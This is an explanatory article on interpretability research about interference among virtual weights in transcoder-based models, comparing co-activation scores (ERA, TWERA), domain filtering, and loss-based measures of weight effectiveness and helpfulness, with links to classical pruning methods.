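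$$\mathbf{y} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}),$$

where *A* is a matrix of ideal weights and every entry of **v** is −0.1. The model approximates this with separate matrices for compressing and expanding the features:

$$\mathbf{y}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{up}}W_{\mathrm{down}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The model has 128 input features and 128 output features, connected through only 16 dimensions. Each input feature is active 30% of the time. The features form eight blocks, each with 16 input and 16 output features. Ideal weights are nonzero only within a block, and only for about 10% of the pairs there, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This leaves about 200 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. Many of these connections are weak, so interference weights can easily be as large.

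The overlap was difficult to produce. For many choices of *A*, the sizes did not overlap, or both training runs reached the same arrangement. With the block structure, Olah and colleagues obtained an overlap and informative differences between seeds, but only in a model that was not fully trained.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the second model's behaviour in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but they had to freeze $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ during training, after trying various other changes to the code and settings. Their model therefore cannot learn where to place its input features. The replication confirms that real and interference weights can overlap in size, but suggests that the result depends on details of the set-up.

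### Two definitions of interference

The toy models make it possible to define interference precisely, and Olah and colleagues use two definitions. One compares each observed weight with the ideal weight, the value it would have if the features did not need to share dimensions. Interference is the difference between them:

$$U_{ij} = U^{\mathrm{ideal}}_{ij} + U^{\mathrm{interference}}_{ij}.$$

The other definition uses the effect on the loss,

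$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{model without } U_{ij}) - L(\text{model}).$$

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a trained transformer. It counts a weight as real if removing it raises the loss by more than a cutoff of 0.0001, and as interference otherwise.

The definitions can disagree, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Ideal weight | Observed weight | Interference as distance from ideal | Verdict based on loss |
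|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real connection that compression has weakened | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | Real |
| Positive weight between features that never act together | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Interference |
| Accidental weight that happens to help | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Real |
| Useful connection that the model could not fit in | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Nothing to remove |

The comparison with ideal weights splits a weight into two parts, whereas the loss test classifies the weight as a whole. The loss test also works for inhibition. If a negative weight correctly keeps a target inactive, removing the weight lets the target fire and raises the loss. If the target would have stayed inactive anyway, removing the weight has no effect.

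But the loss test checks one weight at a time, and Arora and colleagues point out that weights can interact when several change together. Suppose two sources always have the same activation, and their weights to a target are 0.5 and −0.5. Removing either weight alone changes the target's input, so both may count as real, even though their contributions cancel and removing both leaves the input unchanged.

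### Why neither definition works for large models

To find a language model's ideal weights, researchers would have to build a version with a separate, adjustable weight for every pair of features and train it further. Olah and colleagues expect interference weights to disappear in such a model, with some complications. Real features are not perfectly clean, so some interference slightly lowers the loss and would remain unless training included a small penalty on weights. Training several matrices at once might also change the features, and the enlarged model could learn useful connections that the original never had. A more practical version would keep the virtual weights fixed and learn only which ones to switch off.

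Either version needs at least one trainable parameter for each of the 47 trillion virtual weights in the largest CLT for 18L, and training usually requires storing several more values per parameter.

Measuring each weight's effect on the loss avoids the memory problem but may need even more computation. Testing all 47 trillion weights on one million tokens each would mean processing 4.7 × 10¹⁹ tokens. Even that would be a small test, since an average source feature is active on only about nine in a million tokens. Measuring the loss effect of every weight required too much computation even for the one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights*.

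Compressed sensing, which recovers sparse data from a small number of measurements, may not be able to recover the ideal weights from the model's actual weights. The ideal weights are probably sparse, but the method also requires each actual weight to be a fixed linear combination of them. Olah's 2023 formula assumes this, but Olah and colleagues now doubt it. In their counterexample, the model must multiply each of two features by two. If the features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, a single weight of 2 handles both, whereas the linear formula would add the two ideal weights and give 4.

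Olah and colleagues do think that, with some clever tricks, researchers could apply the compute-heavy definitions to a small number of weights in a real model. The results could then serve as a check on scores that need less compute and are practical for the whole table, such as those based on co-activation.

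## How do co-activation statistics correct the weights?

A large virtual weight has no effect if its two features are never active together. One remedy is to multiply the weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as one of two basic solutions to interference. The other is to study only the features that are active in a narrow domain, such as addition.

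### Expected residual attribution

At any one token, a source feature *s* contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the input of a target feature *t* through the residual stream. Expected residual attribution (ERA) counts this contribution only where the target is active, and averages it over all the tokens in a dataset:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s V_{st}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}.$$

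$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is one if the target is active and zero otherwise. The virtual weight is the same at every token, so it can move outside the average. This leaves the source's average activation, counted as zero at every token where the target is inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues credit Dunefsky and colleagues with computing the same quantity earlier, and compare it to averaging the attribution graphs of many tokens. This quantity includes only residual-direct paths. Activations are never negative, so an ERA score is either zero or has the same sign as the virtual weight.

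ERA takes little compute because only pairs of active features change the running total. In the largest CLT for 18L, an average token has fewer than 4,000 such pairs. If every token were average, a sample of 150 million tokens would contain at most about 570 billion different pairs, or 1.2% of the 47 trillion virtual weights. Nearly all ERA scores would therefore be exactly zero because the sample is too small to include most pairs.

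### Weighting by the target's activation

ERA treats all tokens where the target is active alike, whether it is barely active or at its maximum. But weak activations are often polysemantic, so they may have little to do with the concept that the feature seems to represent. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each token by the target's activation, which gives target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

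$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

This is the average of the source's contribution, with each token counting in proportion to the target's activation there.

Suppose a target feature has an activation of 10 on the names of board games, which make up one token in 1,000, and an activation of 0.5 on assorted other text, which makes up nine tokens in 1,000. Two source features each have a virtual weight of 1 to this target. One has an activation of 4 on the game names, and the other has an activation of 4 on the assorted text. The ERA score is 0.004 for the game-name source and 0.036 for the other, so ERA ranks the source that accompanies the target's weak activations far higher. TWERA reverses the order, with scores of about 2.8 for the game-name source and 1.2 for the other.

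Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ also removes the effect of how common the target is. Suppose a source has a virtual weight of 1 to each of two targets and an activation of 5 whenever either target fires. If one target is active on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.01%, the ERA scores are 0.05 and 0.0005, but both TWERA scores are 5. This makes TWERA better suited to listing a feature's outputs, which may differ greatly in frequency. But a rare target's score depends on very few tokens. If the target fires equally strongly on three tokens in the sample, the source's activation on each one gets a third of the weight in the average, even if it is a coincidence.

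### Four worked pairs

In each of these invented pairs, the target is active on 1% of tokens, always with an activation of 2.

| Pair | Virtual weight | Source activity | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never active with the target | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 whenever the target fires | 0.02 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 on a tenth of the tokens where the target fires | 0.01 | 1 |
| D | −5 | Always silences the target | 0 | 0 |

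For pair B, the average inside ERA is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and multiplying by the weight gives 0.02. For TWERA, $\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]$ is 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2 and $\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ is 0.02, so TWERA multiplies the weight by 10, which gives 2. For pair C, ERA is 0.001 × 5 × 2 = 0.01 and TWERA is (0.01 / 0.02) × 2 = 1. Because the target has the same activation whenever it fires, TWERA equals ERA divided by 0.01, the fraction of tokens on which the target is active.

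Both scores remove pair A, as intended. They also remove pair D, even though D's weight keeps its target inactive whenever the source is active.

Pair B ranks above pair C even though B's weight is a tenth of C's. The ranking is correct for average contributions, since B contributes 2 every time the target fires, while C contributes 10 only one time in ten. But it is wrong about which connection is stronger when the source is active.

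Weights and scores differ partly in their units. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder vectors leaves the transcoder's output unchanged, but halves all the feature's outgoing virtual weights. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends only on the product of activation and decoder length, so it is the same for both versions. Raw weights from two sources are therefore hard to compare unless we know how active each source typically is. ERA and TWERA include the activation, so they do not have this problem.

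Neither formula subtracts the co-activation that would occur by chance, so a source that is active almost everywhere can score highly for many unrelated targets. If the source and target are statistically independent, $\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[a_t]\,\mathbb{E}[a_s]$, and TWERA reduces to the virtual weight times the source's average activation.

### Results on 18L and the dependence on data

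Ameisen and colleagues used the TWERA score to reorder the connections of the game-name feature in 18L. The few sensible connections among those with the largest raw weights stayed near the top, and more interpretable connections replaced many of the unrelated ones.

Features that are active on the same tokens tend to concern the same subject, so a list sorted by co-activation alone might look as sensible as one sorted by the corrected weights. The sensible-looking list is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the virtual weights contain useful information beneath the interference. Comparing the two lists would show how much the weights add.

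Ameisen and colleagues found signs that the co-activation statistics dominate. Many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, as in pair B. So TWERA not only removes large interference weights but also substantially changes which of the remaining connections appear important.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that this makes TWERA sensitive to the choice of dataset and limits its reliability as a weight-based method. They infer the sensitivity from the gap between TWERA and the raw weights rather than from a comparison of datasets, but it follows from the formula. In pair C, the source is active on a tenth of the tokens where the target fires. In another dataset, that share might be half, which would raise the TWERA score from 1 to 5 and rank C above B, even though the model and the transcoder are the same.

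How serious this is depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know which connections the model uses on ordinary text needs statistics from ordinary text, but the result then describes the model only on that text.

WeightLens, Golimblevskaia and colleagues' description method, uses no co-activation data. But its first criterion, that a connection must be unusually large, cannot remove interference by itself. If the virtual weights from one layer of GPT-2 small were normally distributed, the weights of about 33 of the layer's 24,576 features would exceed the threshold of three standard deviations by chance.

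WeightLens also has to run the model on each candidate token, which helps filter out connections between unrelated features. For example, a layer 21 feature in Gemma-2-2B responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, yet one of its strongest connections comes from a feature for questions and FAQ-like text.

### Tests against known answers

In their note on toy models, Olah and colleagues compared four cheap ways to identify real weights:

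- the size of the raw weight
- expected attribution, which corresponds to ERA
- target-weighted attribution, which corresponds to TWERA
- frequency, or how often the weight is in use.

They identified the real weights by each weight's effect on the loss, and also used these effects as an ideal ranking. They first plotted precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against recall (the share of real weights that are selected).

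Recall treats all real weights as equally important, but removing some does far more damage than removing others. Olah and colleagues therefore replaced it with "loss gain", which adds up the effects on the loss of removing each selected weight individually, and found the results much more promising. A method can score well on loss gain while missing many real weights, if those weights matter little. But because loss gain considers weights one at a time, it does not directly measure how well a model would work with only the selected weights.

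These toy models are also a poor test of co-activation scores. In the main experiments, the input features were uncorrelated. In the more realistic of the two models, each input feature was active 30% of the time, so even unrelated features were often active together. The case that motivated ERA and TWERA, a large weight between features that are never active together, rarely occurs there.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 on their version of the second toy model. They evaluated each method by keeping only its highest-ranked weights, setting the others to zero, and measuring the loss. This takes account of interactions between weights, which single removals miss. They also added two methods that use the loss to rank the weights:

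- Expected Gradients estimates each weight's importance from the gradient of the loss, averaged over random points between the complete model and one with the weights set to zero.
- Matryoshka Attribution learns a score for every weight. At each training step, it draws a random number *k*, uses a soft mask to keep roughly the *k* highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The result is a single ranking that should work for any number of retained weights.

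After 3,000 training steps, both methods did far better than the four scores that need little compute. When the criterion was the effect of removing a single weight, they came close to the ideal ranking. The gradient method was best at recovering the connections in the matrix that defines the task. Matryoshka Attribution, trained with the optimiser Adam, was best at choosing sets of weights to keep. It also ranked the interference weights by how much they help or harm, so removing the worst ones brought the loss below that of the original model.

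The advantage of loss-based methods makes sense if we multiply a virtual weight by an adjustable factor *m*, and ask how the loss *L* changes as *m* moves away from 1. For a ReLU target,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\,g_t\big]\,V_{st},$$

where $g_t$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the target's activation. ERA is the same expression with $g_t$ set to 1. It therefore measures how much a source contributes to an active target, but not whether the contribution improves the prediction. An interference weight that regularly pushes its target in the wrong direction gets the same score as an equally active useful weight.

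However, the toy model has only 16,384 virtual weights. Matryoshka Attribution needs a trainable score for each weight it ranks, which is impractical for a large CLT. ERA and TWERA need only a record of activations from running the model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats both as approximations of a weight's effect on the model's predictions, assuming that large effects inside the model carry through to its output. The paper uses a more direct measure, which it considers quite similar to ERA and TWERA, and suggests that large models may need further scalable approximations of this kind.

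### Restricting the graph to one domain

Researchers can reduce the number of features instead of correcting each weight. Ameisen and colleagues ran their models on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. In 18L, this left 2,931 features, which form at most 4.3 million pairs, about ten million times fewer than the full table of virtual weights. Most of the connections in the resulting graph were interpretable.

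The remaining weights keep their raw values, so a tiny weight cannot rank near the top just because its features are often active. Inhibitory connections also stay in the graph. Pair D, for example, would keep its weight of −5 as long as its source and target were each active somewhere in the domain.

But the restriction applies to features individually, not to pairs. A feature for sums that start with 12 and a later one for sums that start with 80 would both pass, although they might never be active on the same prompt, so a large weight between them could still be interference. Addition is also an unusually convenient domain because researchers can list every prompt and plot each feature's response to all of them. In most domains, they have to decide which texts and features belong.

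*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) proposes a way to make that choice. Its domain is a biology textbook, which it compares with textbooks on world history and geology. A feature makes the shortlist if it is sufficiently active in the biology text, more typical of biology than of the other subjects, or concentrated in particular chapters. The method then examines example texts for each feature and keeps the feature only if it represents a visible concept that belongs to biology and is distinctive of it. This removes many features for punctuation, formatting and general academic prose, which would pass a simple activity threshold.

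They then build two graphs from the remaining features. One links features that occur in the same sentences and measures each link's strength with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sentences containing both features divided by the number containing at least one. If one feature occurs in 100 sentences, another in 50, and both in 30, the index is 30/120 = 0.25. A feature that occurs in all of 10,000 sentences has an index of only 0.005 with the feature that occurs in 50. Unlike TWERA, this measure penalises features that are active everywhere. It uses no weights, however, so it shows which concepts appear together but not whether one affects the other.

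The other graph uses a transcoder to connect sparse autoencoder features in layer 20 of a Gemma model to features in layer 21. Winnicki and colleagues describe two versions of this graph. The static version is a library of possible pathways based on the transcoder and summary statistics, while the dynamic version shows the pathways active in a particular passage. The transcoder graphs in their results are dynamic. Even within one subject, they treat the fixed connections as candidates and use the text to select among them.

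Filtering by meaning can remove features that the model uses, a problem that filtering by activity does not have. A feature for punctuation or sentence structure may be part of how the model processes a biological statement. If the filter removes it, the graph becomes easier to read but omits a step of the computation.

### Connections that keep features silent

Pair D shows a general problem with co-activation scores: the most effective inhibition gets the lowest score. Suppose a target's other inputs add up to 8, and a source has a virtual weight of −5 to it. If the source's activation is 1, the target's activation falls to 3, and ERA counts a contribution of −5. If the source's activation is 2, the target is inactive, and ERA counts nothing.

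Ameisen and colleagues found an important circuit of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known people or familiar questions suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but attribution graphs leave out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues warn that global weights don't solve this problem if researchers then filter them by co-activation.

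The counterfactual estimate, which compares the target's activation with and without the connection, does capture inhibition. Suppose the source in pair D has an activation of 1 on 0.5% of tokens, and the target's activation on those tokens would be 3 without the connection. The connection's effect is then −3 on those tokens, or −0.015 averaged over all tokens. For ReLU targets, the same calculation gives 0 for pair A, 0.02 for B and 0.002 for C. Ranked by magnitude, pair D moves from last place to second. Pair C drops because removing its contribution of 10 lowers the target's activation by only 2.

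*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature that fires strongly on line breaks in code and only weakly on some other whitespace tokens. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but they are misleading because inputs through attention roughly cancel their variation. Negative weights from whitespace tokens explain the feature's behaviour. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar input through attention, but because of the negative weights, the other whitespace tokens need more input to activate the feature. A measure based on the counterfactual estimate ranked these negative weights near the top.

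This estimate takes far more computation than ERA. The calculation can skip inactive sources, which have no effect to measure, but it has to include inactive targets. In the largest CLT for 18L, 88 features are active at an average token, and virtual weights connect them to targets in roughly 400 million source-target pairs. ERA needs fewer than 4,000 pairs for the same token. The full calculation was feasible for the one-layer model because it has only 4,096 transcoder features.

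For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that could plausibly have been active. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented name "Michael Batkin", and included features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This brings the "can't answer" features into the analysis, but someone first has to guess which contrast matters. To avoid that guess, they also propose removing active features one at a time and recording which silent features then become active. This would find targets that a single source suppresses, but could miss a target that two sources suppress, since removing either one alone might leave it silent.

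## Which weights affect a model's predictions?

ERA and TWERA measure how much a source contributes to a target's input, but not whether that contribution changes the model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson, measures the effect on predictions directly. They trained a very small transformer to keep the computation manageable, then scored every one of its virtual weights.

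### The model and its six families of weights

The transformer has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 1,024 ReLU neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its context window is 1,024 tokens. It has 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation layers or biases. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

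On held-out text, the model's loss is 3.38 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, so the model's weights reduce the loss by 4.94 nats. The loss was still falling when training stopped.

The researchers then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the MLP layer. Their table of virtual weights connects four kinds of unit: input tokens, input positions, transcoder features and output logits. Tokens and positions together make 5,120 inputs. The weights fall into six families:

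| Family | What each weight measures | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | Direct effect of an input on an output score | 21.0 million |
| Features→Logits | Effect of a feature on an output score | 16.8 million |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | Effect of an input on an output score, through one attention head | 83.9 million |
| Tokens→Features | Direct effect of an input on a feature | 21.0 million |
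| Tokens→OV→Features | Effect of an input on a feature, through one attention head | 83.9 million |
| QK | Effect of a pair of inputs on one head's attention score | 104.9 million |

There are about 331 million of these weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the transformer. Combined with the softmax, the feature thresholds and a correction for the transcoder's error, they reproduce the transformer's output exactly.

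### Effectiveness

The effectiveness of a weight is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities. One way to measure this is the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the weight, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Turner and colleagues use an estimate of it:

$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{a}^\top F\,\mathbf{a}\big], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top.$$

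The vector **a** lists how much the weight adds to each logit at a given token, and **p** lists the model's output probabilities there. $\mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{a})$ is the variance of the entries of **a**, with each vocabulary token weighted by its probability. The Fisher information matrix *F* gives the same variance in another notation. The variance is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, which is the right result because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

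The factor of one half and the squared effect come from a Taylor expansion. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (Berman, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero when nothing changes, so it has a minimum there and no linear term. The first remaining term is quadratic, with the Fisher information as its coefficient.

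If a weight affects only one logit, *j*, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

Here *s* is the activity of the source, which is 1 for an input token that is present, the activation for a feature, and the amount of attention for a path through a head. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is largest when token *j* has a probability of 50%, and close to zero when the token is almost certain or almost impossible. Suppose an input token has a weight of 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.1%, and a weight of 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 40%. Wherever the input token is present, the first weight contributes about 0.002 to the average and the second contributes 0.12, so the larger weight has a sixtieth of the effectiveness of the smaller one.

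To get **a** for a weight into a feature, the researchers multiply the counterfactual estimate of the change in the feature's activation by the feature's logit weights. For a QK weight, they first calculate how removing it would change the attention pattern. If a token receives half of a head's attention and the weight adds 1 to its score, removing the weight cuts the token's share to 27%. The effect on the output then depends on how much the head's contribution from that token differs from the head's average contribution, since moving attention between tokens with identical effects doesn't change the output. The QK calculation is less exact than the others because the researchers assume that no feature switches on or off and leave out some interactions between features.

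The average in the simplified formula does not contain *w*, so a single pass over the data can collect the averages for all pairs. Each average is then multiplied by $w^2/2$ at the end. Turner and colleagues scored all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens.

### Helpfulness

Effectiveness has no sign, so it can't distinguish a weight that improves predictions from one that spoils them. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for useful weights. For a weight to logit *j*,

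$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big],$$

where *t* is the token that actually comes next, and $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is one if that token is *j* and zero otherwise. Removing a positive weight lowers the score of *j* and leaves more probability for all other tokens, which is the gain in the first term. The second term is the cost on the occasions when *j* was the right answer.

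The two measures are closely related. For weights to logits, we can rewrite the formula as

$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(\mathbf{1}_{j=t} - p_j)\big].$$

The first term is the exact KL divergence that effectiveness approximates, and it is never negative. The average in the second term is positive if the model gives *j* too little probability when the source is active, and negative if it gives *j* too much. A weight is therefore harmful only if it raises a probability that is already too high or lowers one that is already too low, and the second term outweighs the first. For small weights, the first term grows with the square of *w* and the second only in proportion to *w*, which is one reason to expect the most effective weights to be helpful.

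The average in the second term is also the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. If training could adjust every virtual weight separately, it would drive this gradient to zero, and no weight to a logit would be harmful. But the virtual weights far outnumber the parameters that determine them, so training can't correct each one. Some of the harmful weights may also exist because training stopped early.

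A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of data to find whether it helps or hurts on average. The formula above covers only the three families that end at logits. For the others, the researchers had to run the model again without the weight. They therefore measured helpfulness only for selected weights and for random samples, which they tested on one billion tokens.

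### The link to classical pruning

Effectiveness descends from methods for pruning, which means removing weights from a network to make it smaller. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, argued that a small weight is not necessarily an unimportant one. They scored each parameter *u* by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,u^2,$$

where *h* is the curvature of the error, or how sharply the error rises as the parameter moves away from its trained value. On a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits, deleting parameters in order of this score raised the error far less than deleting the smallest ones. The sum of the scores predicted the actual error well until about 30% of the parameters were gone. After that, interactions between the deleted parameters and higher-order effects became too large.

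Optimal Brain Damage assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, where deleting a parameter can't improve the network. This holds for real parameters at the end of training but not for virtual weights, which are products of parameters, so a virtual weight can have a high score and still be harmful.

A later method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for interactions between weights and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* reports strong interactions in every problem tested. On a small network for the logical function XOR, simpler methods sometimes deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. The idea of pruning a network to understand it is more than thirty years old. On another problem in the paper, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced 58 weights to 14, few enough to recover the logical rules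 that had generated the data.

Berman and colleagues derive a score that multiplies a weight's size by the square root of its Fisher information. In tests on small image classifiers, scores of this kind beat both size alone and Fisher information alone, and Fisher information alone did worse than size in three of four cases. Effectiveness for weights to logits combines the same two quantities. It also resembles Wanda, a popular pruning score that multiplies a weight's size by the typical activity of its input, but effectiveness also depends on the output probabilities.

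Removing a weight entirely can be a large change, so an estimate based on small changes can be wrong. Suppose a weight of −5 holds a token's probability at 1%. Removing it would raise the probability to 60%, a KL divergence of 0.86, but the estimate is only 0.12. For a weight of +5 to a token with the same probability, the true KL divergence is 0.04 and the estimate is again 0.12. Effectiveness can therefore be too low for strongly suppressive weights. Berman and colleagues address this by recalculating the Fisher information as the weight is reduced to zero, though the most accurate version of their score was often only negligibly better.

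### Four examples

The study's main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Of the three paths through the model, the direct path most strongly promotes " Mrs", the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but "E" is the only continuation to which all three give a fairly high score.

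The largest direct weight from "IN", the one to "utions", makes the prediction worse whenever it changes the output, because the pair never occurs in the training text. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top of the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often. All the top tokens were now plausible upper-case continuations of "IN".

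The direct weights from "IN" differ much more in effectiveness than in size. The median weight is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is about a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

Raw weights are sometimes helpful. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights go to tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting the weights by effectiveness barely changes the list.

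A third feature, for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, falls between these two cases. Its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. The connections at the top are then mostly useful, but some are still harmful because the feature's most harmful weights are also among its more effective ones.

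The newline feature shows why effectiveness matters inside the model. Its negative weights from whitespace tokens explain its behaviour, and its 50 strongest activations are all in repeated blocks of declarations, which are common in languages such as Java. The feature also has large positive weights from positions. To find out how much these matter, the researchers added up the direct input from positions and the input from positions through attention in 271 texts. The sum never exceeded about 30% of the input that the feature needs to fire.

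The rest comes mainly from attention to pieces of code such as "public" and ");", which indicate that the text is the right kind of code. The negative weights that exclude other whitespace rank near the top by effectiveness but last by raw weight.

### How help and harm are distributed

To see whether the examples are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, including many from the extremes of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Moderately effective weights were some helpful and some harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

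Raw size showed no such consistent pattern. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and the largest weights were clearly helpful in only some families. A cutoff on effectiveness is therefore a reasonable way to find weights that are certainly important, but it can't separate useful connections from interference in the large middle group.

In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The positive helpfulness values added up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones.

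### How many weights can be removed?

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them should leave a small set that a person could read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order from least to most effective and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
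| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

An increase of 0.011 nats is about 0.2% of the model's total improvement over uniform guessing, and 0.070 nats is about 1.4%. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer.

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage at every stage than removing the least effective first. The same was true within each family, except that effectiveness was not clearly better than size for negative weights from features to logits. This may be partly because the estimate tends to underrate strong suppression.

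A person would still have to interpret 50 million weights to understand a one-layer model. The random sample gives an estimate of how much further a perfect score could reduce that number. Keeping every weight with positive average helpfulness would leave nearly half the table, but many of those weights do almost nothing. In the sample, the most helpful 2.43% of weights supplied 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% supplied 99%.

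Across the whole table, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights and 13.6% about 45 million. The first figure is uncertain because it depends on fewer than 200 sampled weights. Both figures also come from adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and a model with all the other weights removed at once might behave quite differently.

### Comparison with ERA and TWERA

Turner and colleagues advise against reading much into their change from ERA and TWERA to effectiveness. Their plot of effectiveness against expected attribution for about 27,000 weights supports their view that the measures are similar. But they modified expected attribution for this comparison, using the counterfactual estimate for weights into features and gradients for weights into attention scores and output probabilities. The original ERA leaves out inputs that keep a feature inactive, so the agreement doesn't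 show that it would correctly rank weights that have this effect.

Effectiveness also ranks rare but strong connections higher than ERA does, because it squares each contribution before averaging. A source that contributes 10 on one token in a hundred has the same ERA score as one that contributes 1 on ten tokens in a hundred, provided that the target is active each time. If the effect on the output is proportional to the contribution, the first source has ten times the effectiveness of the second.

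### Why the researchers blame the basis

The researchers suspect that no other way of scoring weights would make the table much sparser. Helpfulness is their most direct measure of a single weight's importance, and a large share of the weights are helpful. Pruning by effectiveness can already reduce the weights to a similar share before the loss gets worse. They think the basis, which is the set of units that the weights connect, limits how sparse the table can be.

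The number of weights needed to describe the same computation can depend heavily on the basis. Suppose that each of 100 tokens that end words makes each of 100 tokens that begin words more likely. Describing this in a table of tokens takes 10,000 weights, all of them helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 200 weights, 100 into the unit and 100 out of it. No method of removing weights can turn the first description into the second. Turner and colleagues suggest units of this sort, such as units for languages or parts of speech. They also note that several of their transcoder features are polysemantic, and that the four attention heads probably are too.

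Three of the six families (Tokens→Logits, Tokens→OV→Logits and QK) involve no features, and they contain 63% of the weights, so better transcoder features would not be enough. The vocabulary itself would also need to be broken down into more general units.

The argument against better scoring is weaker. Arora and colleagues point out that fully describing how *n* components interact would require testing all 2ⁿ subsets of them. In their toy model, learning jointly which weights to keep worked better than scoring each weight separately. The same might be true of the one-layer transformer, although the method would have to learn 331 million scores. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed more weights partly because it adjusted the ones that remained, which Turner and colleagues did not do. Such adjustments might make the table sparser, but the table would then describe a slightly different model. Even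 2% of the table would have more than twice as many entries as the transformer has parameters.

A smaller set of weights is also not necessarily easier to understand. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular, but that the circuits for individual image classes did not use a smaller share of the remaining weights.

Other researchers have since questioned whether learned features are the right units. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire describe neurons as sparse, predictable and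 easy to summarise. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition.

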